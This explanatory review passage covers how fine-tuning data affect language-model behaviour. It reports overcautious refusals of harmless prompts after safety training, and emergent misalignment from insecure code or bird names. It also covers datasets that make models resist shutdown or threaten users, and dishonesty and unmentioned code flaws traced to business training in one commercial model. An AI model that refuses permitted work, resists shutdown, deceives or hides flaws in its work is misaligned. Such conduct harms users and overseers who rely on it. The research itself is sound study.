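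LIMA had no control to show what its 13 refusals contributed. Bianchi and colleagues varied the number of safety examples, mixing between 100 and 2,000 of them with 20,000 examples from a cleaned copy of Alpaca. The requests in the safety examples came from people who had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the new responses, most of which were refusals.

Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. General performance hardly changed. On part of AlpacaEval, the win rate was 30.2% without safety examples and 33.0% with 2,000, a difference within the margin of error. Models whose safety examples phrased harmful requests only as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", were more likely to comply with harmful requests phrased as instructions.

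### Refusals of harmless requests

With 2,000 safety examples in its training data, the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The general benchmarks did not reveal this because they contain few questions that look dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless requests resembling harmful ones.

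Later work supports that suspicion. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that harmful requests also have harmless parts. A request for a fake testimonial video may begin with "Can you help me create", and training a model to refuse the request also links those words to refusal. For each harmful training request, they had GPT-4o write a harmless version that kept as much of the original as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally.

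They then trained a Llama 3 model, most of whose refusals had already been removed, on a set of refusals plus either about 22,000 harmless Alpaca examples or 248 of the matched harmless ones. The table shows how often the model refused harmless prompts.

| Harmless prompts | Before training | With Alpaca | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics | 0% | 96% | 1% |
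| Database queries | 0.8% | 99% | 5% |
| Prompts chosen to look harmful | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |

A small number of well-chosen examples did far more than a large general dataset to teach the model when not to refuse. The Alpaca figures are much worse than anything Bianchi and colleagues reported, but the experiments aren't directly comparable. Xue and colleagues gave refusals their own weight in the loss, started from a model that was already an assistant, and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

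Even the matched examples left the model refusing most of the harmless prompts that looked harmful. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested three fixes that are applied after training. All three made the four Llama chat models it tested answer more unsafe prompts as well as more safe ones. The newest model, Llama 3.1 8B, kept a better balance than the others.

Instruction data also seem to set this balance in at least one large commercial model family. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) applied only the instruction tuning stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of unsafe answers and needless refusals, these models scored much like the finished products, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers had not expected this and do not extend the claim to other developers' models.

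The same team reports in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* that when instruction data cause an unwanted trait, deleting the examples that display it often works surprisingly poorly.

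## Ordinary-looking data with unexpected effects

Some datasets change a model's behaviour on subjects that never come up in the data. Someone who read only the training examples of insecure code or old bird names would struggle to guess their effect. A filter that deletes examples of an unwanted trait can't work if no example displays the trait. By contrast, when Alpaca and WildChat shifted models' political stances, researchers could find related answers among the training examples.

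### Insecure code and outdated bird names

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned existing assistant models on simple coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. Afterwards, the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to generally harmful behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

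*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), summarising the experiment, reports that models did not become harmful when trained on secure code or on insecure code with an educational purpose. The educational control is especially useful because its answers also contained security flaws. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a similar result, in which the broad harm disappeared when the user explicitly asked for the same insecure code. Whether training on insecure code caused broad harm therefore depended on the request.

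Models trained on such data are far from consistently harmful. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained four open models on the same insecure code and had GPT-5.4 score their answers to 2,000 ordinary chat prompts, from 0 for harmless to 100 for clearly evil. The average score was 27.7, compared with 49.9 for the original models with a system prompt instructing them to be evil. The researchers also trained a version of Olmo 3.1 on bad medical advice. Only 4.5% of its answers to the eight test questions from the original study were both coherent and misaligned.

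Betley and colleagues later found that training on data with no harmful content can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. They trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began answering unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. According to Marks and colleagues, it said there were 38 US states, which was correct only from 1876 to 1889. Safety training has nothing to do with the number of states, so a loss of safety training can't explain this result.

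### A collection of 6,575 datasets

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets like these. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) published 6,575 more, each with about 150 request-response pairs. Training Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, on any of these datasets makes one of eight chosen behaviours more common, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed, preferring academia or answering as if in the 19th century.

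One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. A model judge rated this dataset as natural as a sample of the Tülu 3 data. Three other models read the examples, and all picked the wrong effect from a list of eight behaviours. All three missed the intended behaviour for 20% of the collection.

Ye and colleagues then trained five other models on every dataset. Two were Llama models and three were larger Qwen models, with up to 14 billion parameters.

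| Datasets | Share that had the effect on all five other models |
|---|---|
| All | 72% |
| Aimed at a 19th-century persona | 85% |
| Aimed at the drunk driving behaviour | 55% |
| Effect predicted correctly by the model readers | 84% |
| Effect missed by all three model readers | 53% |

These figures make it unlikely that most of the effects are quirks of one small model. They are less informative about how strong the effects are, because a dataset passed if it raised the behaviour significantly above the new model's usual rate, and many of the increases were modest. Some effects also didn't reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training, as Betley and colleagues had found with their own datasets. Because the researchers searched for datasets with side effects, the size of the collection doesn't show how often ordinary training data have them.

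### Predicting the effect from the examples

To test whether experts could have predicted these effects, Ye and colleagues showed 64 of the datasets to 25 machine learning researchers. Each person read nine datasets and chose the most likely effect of each from the eight behaviours. One of the nine was an obvious case included as an attention check, which four people failed. The other 21 made 168 predictions.

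Most datasets caused more than one of the behaviours, so Ye and colleagues accepted any behaviour that a dataset caused as a correct answer. A random guess would then be right 50% of the time.

| Who predicted | Any behaviour the dataset caused | The intended behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did somewhat better than chance on both measures. Their margin was largest, at 24 percentage points, on datasets that other models had also predicted easily, and fell to 5 points on the hardest ones.

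Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's 86% comes from one frequent answer. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually chose resisting shutdown, which 67% of the datasets in the study caused. Someone who always gave that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers. The 57% is better evidence that the model could work out what a particular dataset would do, and it is still well over twice the researchers' score.

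### The business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, which people were already using, had been trained in business skills and in dealing with hostile AI agents. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8.

The removal weakened the model's business skills in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. Opus 4.8 no longer misbehaved as Opus 4.7 had, but it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. At the maximum effort setting, Opus 4.7 ended the year with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At the high setting, the balances were $7,971 and $5,787. Anthropic was working on new training to restore the business skills without the dishonesty.

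Anthropic also said at launch that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. It's unclear how much of this improvement came from dropping the business training, because the two models differ in other ways and Anthropic has not published a comparison of the same model with and without that training.

Ye and colleagues describe the business training as a dataset, but Anthropic mentions it while discussing "training environments", a term that usually refers to reinforcement learning, so it may not have involved instruction–response pairs. The side effect is also easier to explain than the one from bird names. A negotiator can often get a better price by bluffing, so training that rewards good deals could reward dishonesty directly. Anthropic has not described the training in enough detail to show whether this happened.

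### The persona account

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain such results with the "persona selection model". In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of people and fictional characters. In their account, later training makes some of these characters more likely to supply the assistant's answers. One would therefore predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that request.

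The idea resembles Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the probability of an explanation:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

Here c is a kind of character, x is the request and y is the response. P(c) is the character's probability before training on the example, and P(y | x, c) is the chance that such a character would give this response. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their total to give probabilities.

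Suppose the assistant is almost certainly careful at the start. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a careful programmer adds an unrequested security flaw 1% of the time, a careless one 20% and a malicious one 90%.

| Flawed answers seen | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| One | 57% | 17% | 26% |
| Two | 2% | 13% | 85% |

If the user asked for the flaw, all three characters might supply it equally often. The probabilities would then stay the same as in the first row, which matches the finding that the same code does no wider harm when the user requests it. The explanation also fits the bird names, since most people who used those names lived in the 19th century. Ibrahim and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for the errors of their warm models.

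However, the calculation exaggerates the effect. After thousands of flawed answers, it would make the malicious character almost certain, but models trained on such data still give many harmless answers. Training adjusts weights and does not literally apply Bayes' rule. It is also easier to explain a result with this account than to predict one, because a security flaw could equally come from a careless programmer, a saboteur or someone being sarcastic. Its advocates need to say beforehand which character a dataset will favour.

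### Evidence from inside the models

Models' internal activity provides better evidence for the persona account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) split this activity into narrow features and compared four open models before and after harmful training. The training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and characters that people use to get around safety rules. It weakened those related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant.

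Vetter and colleagues then changed individual features directly. This made a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought the rate in misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

Features found after harmful training might be a by-product of that training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this possibility by identifying persona-related activity before any harmful training and comparing it with randomly chosen activity. The result supports the claim that training draws on characters the model could already imitate.

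Marks and colleagues warn that these methods may favour their account, because features that carry over from pretraining could be easier to interpret, and so easier to find, than features that form later. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model takes on a generally evil persona. They argue that harmful training spreads to other prompts in the way that training usually does, most strongly to those that resemble the training data. They measured resemblance before the harmful training began:

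distance = 1 − cos(a, m)

Here a is a list of numbers that describes the model's internal activity at the end of a prompt, and m is the average of these lists over all the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so a small distance means the prompt resembles the training data.

The test used 822 chat prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the trained model's answers averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training. Prompts that resembled the training data thus tended to get more harmful answers, and this pattern was a result of the training.

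The format of the data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a wrong answer about blood donation became the output of a short program. They also rewrote insecure code as programming advice. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than advice versions with the same content. The test questions asked for advice or opinions, so they resembled the advice versions more closely.

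To test the persona account, the researchers compared training with two ways of making a model harmful through its prompt.

| Method | Average harmfulness (0–100) | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| System prompt telling the model to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight harmful answers in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

On average, only the trained models were more harmful on prompts close to the training data, but results varied widely between models. For Olmo 3.1, the system prompt gave a correlation of −0.66, about the same as training did (−0.65). The comparison is also evidence only against the idea that training completely changes the model's character. If training makes a malicious character somewhat more likely, that character might still appear mostly on prompts like those in the training data.

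Another experiment is harder to explain with a single evil persona. If every harmful dataset strengthened the same persona, each should change a model's internal activity in a similar way. In Olmo 3.1, the changes from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means the same direction), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice change from the model trained on that advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code change from the same model raised them to 15.3%.

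Similarity alone can't explain all the findings either. It predicts where an effect will be strongest but not what the effect will be, and the link between bird names and the number of US states is hard to explain without the idea of a period or a writer. Similarity also doesn't obviously explain why asking for insecure code prevents the harm. The two accounts may well be compatible, since the kind of character behind the responses could determine what changes while similarity determines which prompts show it most.

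*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes a third explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. The weakened safety features in Vetter and colleagues' study fit this idea. Resisting shutdown was also frequent in Ye and colleagues' collection, and they think this was because the trained models engaged with questions that the original model had met with disclaimers or stock refusals. But if fine-tuning in general eroded safety training, fine-tuning on secure code should do so too, and it did not make models broadly harmful.

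### Why some narrow training stays narrow

Hewitt and colleagues trained models only on poems, recipes or mathematics, and the models still gave ordinary answers to most other requests. The type of training data explains much of the apparent conflict between this result and emergent misalignment. A helpful assistant would write a poem with the requested title, so such a poem gives no reason to expect a harmful character elsewhere. The secure code in Betley and colleagues' control was equally innocent and also did not make the model harmful. The mathematics model's style did spread, most fully to similar requests, as expected from Li and colleagues' account.

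The starting models differed too. Hewitt and colleagues began with base models, which had no settled behaviour as assistants, and counted it a success when training made them answer. The studies of emergent misalignment mostly began with finished assistants, which could become less polite or less likely to refuse. If a base model trained on poems complied with a dangerous request, it would have seemed to be following instructions, but the same response from a finished assistant would count as a change for the worse.

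The strength of the training also affects how far a trait spreads. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often five models showed an unsafe or flattering persona inside the subject of their training and outside it. The two rates followed a regular pattern:

Φ⁻¹(outside) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(inside)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The constants a and b describe how readily the persona spreads between two subjects. If a were −1 and b were 1, a persona that appeared in 16% of answers inside the subject would appear in about 2% outside it. If the inside rate rose to 84%, the outside rate would be 50%. A persona can therefore be nearly invisible outside the subject after light training but become obvious there after heavy training, even if its tendency to spread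 stays the same.

The pattern for the flattering persona explained a median of 94% of the variation in the outside rates for models that the researchers had left out when fitting it. For the unsafe persona, the median was 67%. Common ways of limiting how much training changes a model, including LoRA, made little difference to the pattern. Restricting training to later layers reduced the spread.

Researchers also looked for different things. Hewitt and colleagues mainly measured win rates. A model has little opportunity to give a harmful answer to a question about how US states got their names, so a test made up of such questions could miss a real change in harmfulness. Li and colleagues instead chose their 822 prompts because harmful answers were possible.

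Tests designed to find harm can be unreliable. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of the original eight questions, the harmfulness of the answers varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance from the training data did not predict these swings. A rate based on eight questions may therefore depend heavily on their exact wording.

Small details of the training data can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately and protect it from further harmful training. Much of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then well behaved again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is more fragile than earlier work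 implied. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* replies that the length difference was in the safe answers written for that experiment, not in the earlier studies' datasets, so the difference casts doubt on the rapid realignment but not on the misalignment those studies found.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues against relying on a single rate of misalignment, because that rate depends on the judge, the questions and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. A single rate can also fail to separate a loss of ability from a change in behaviour. The paper's test measures ability and each of eight behaviours separately, and compares each model with one trained on matching harmless data. Models with similar overall rates often differed in which behaviours had changed, and some with low overall rates had changed substantially in at least one behaviour.
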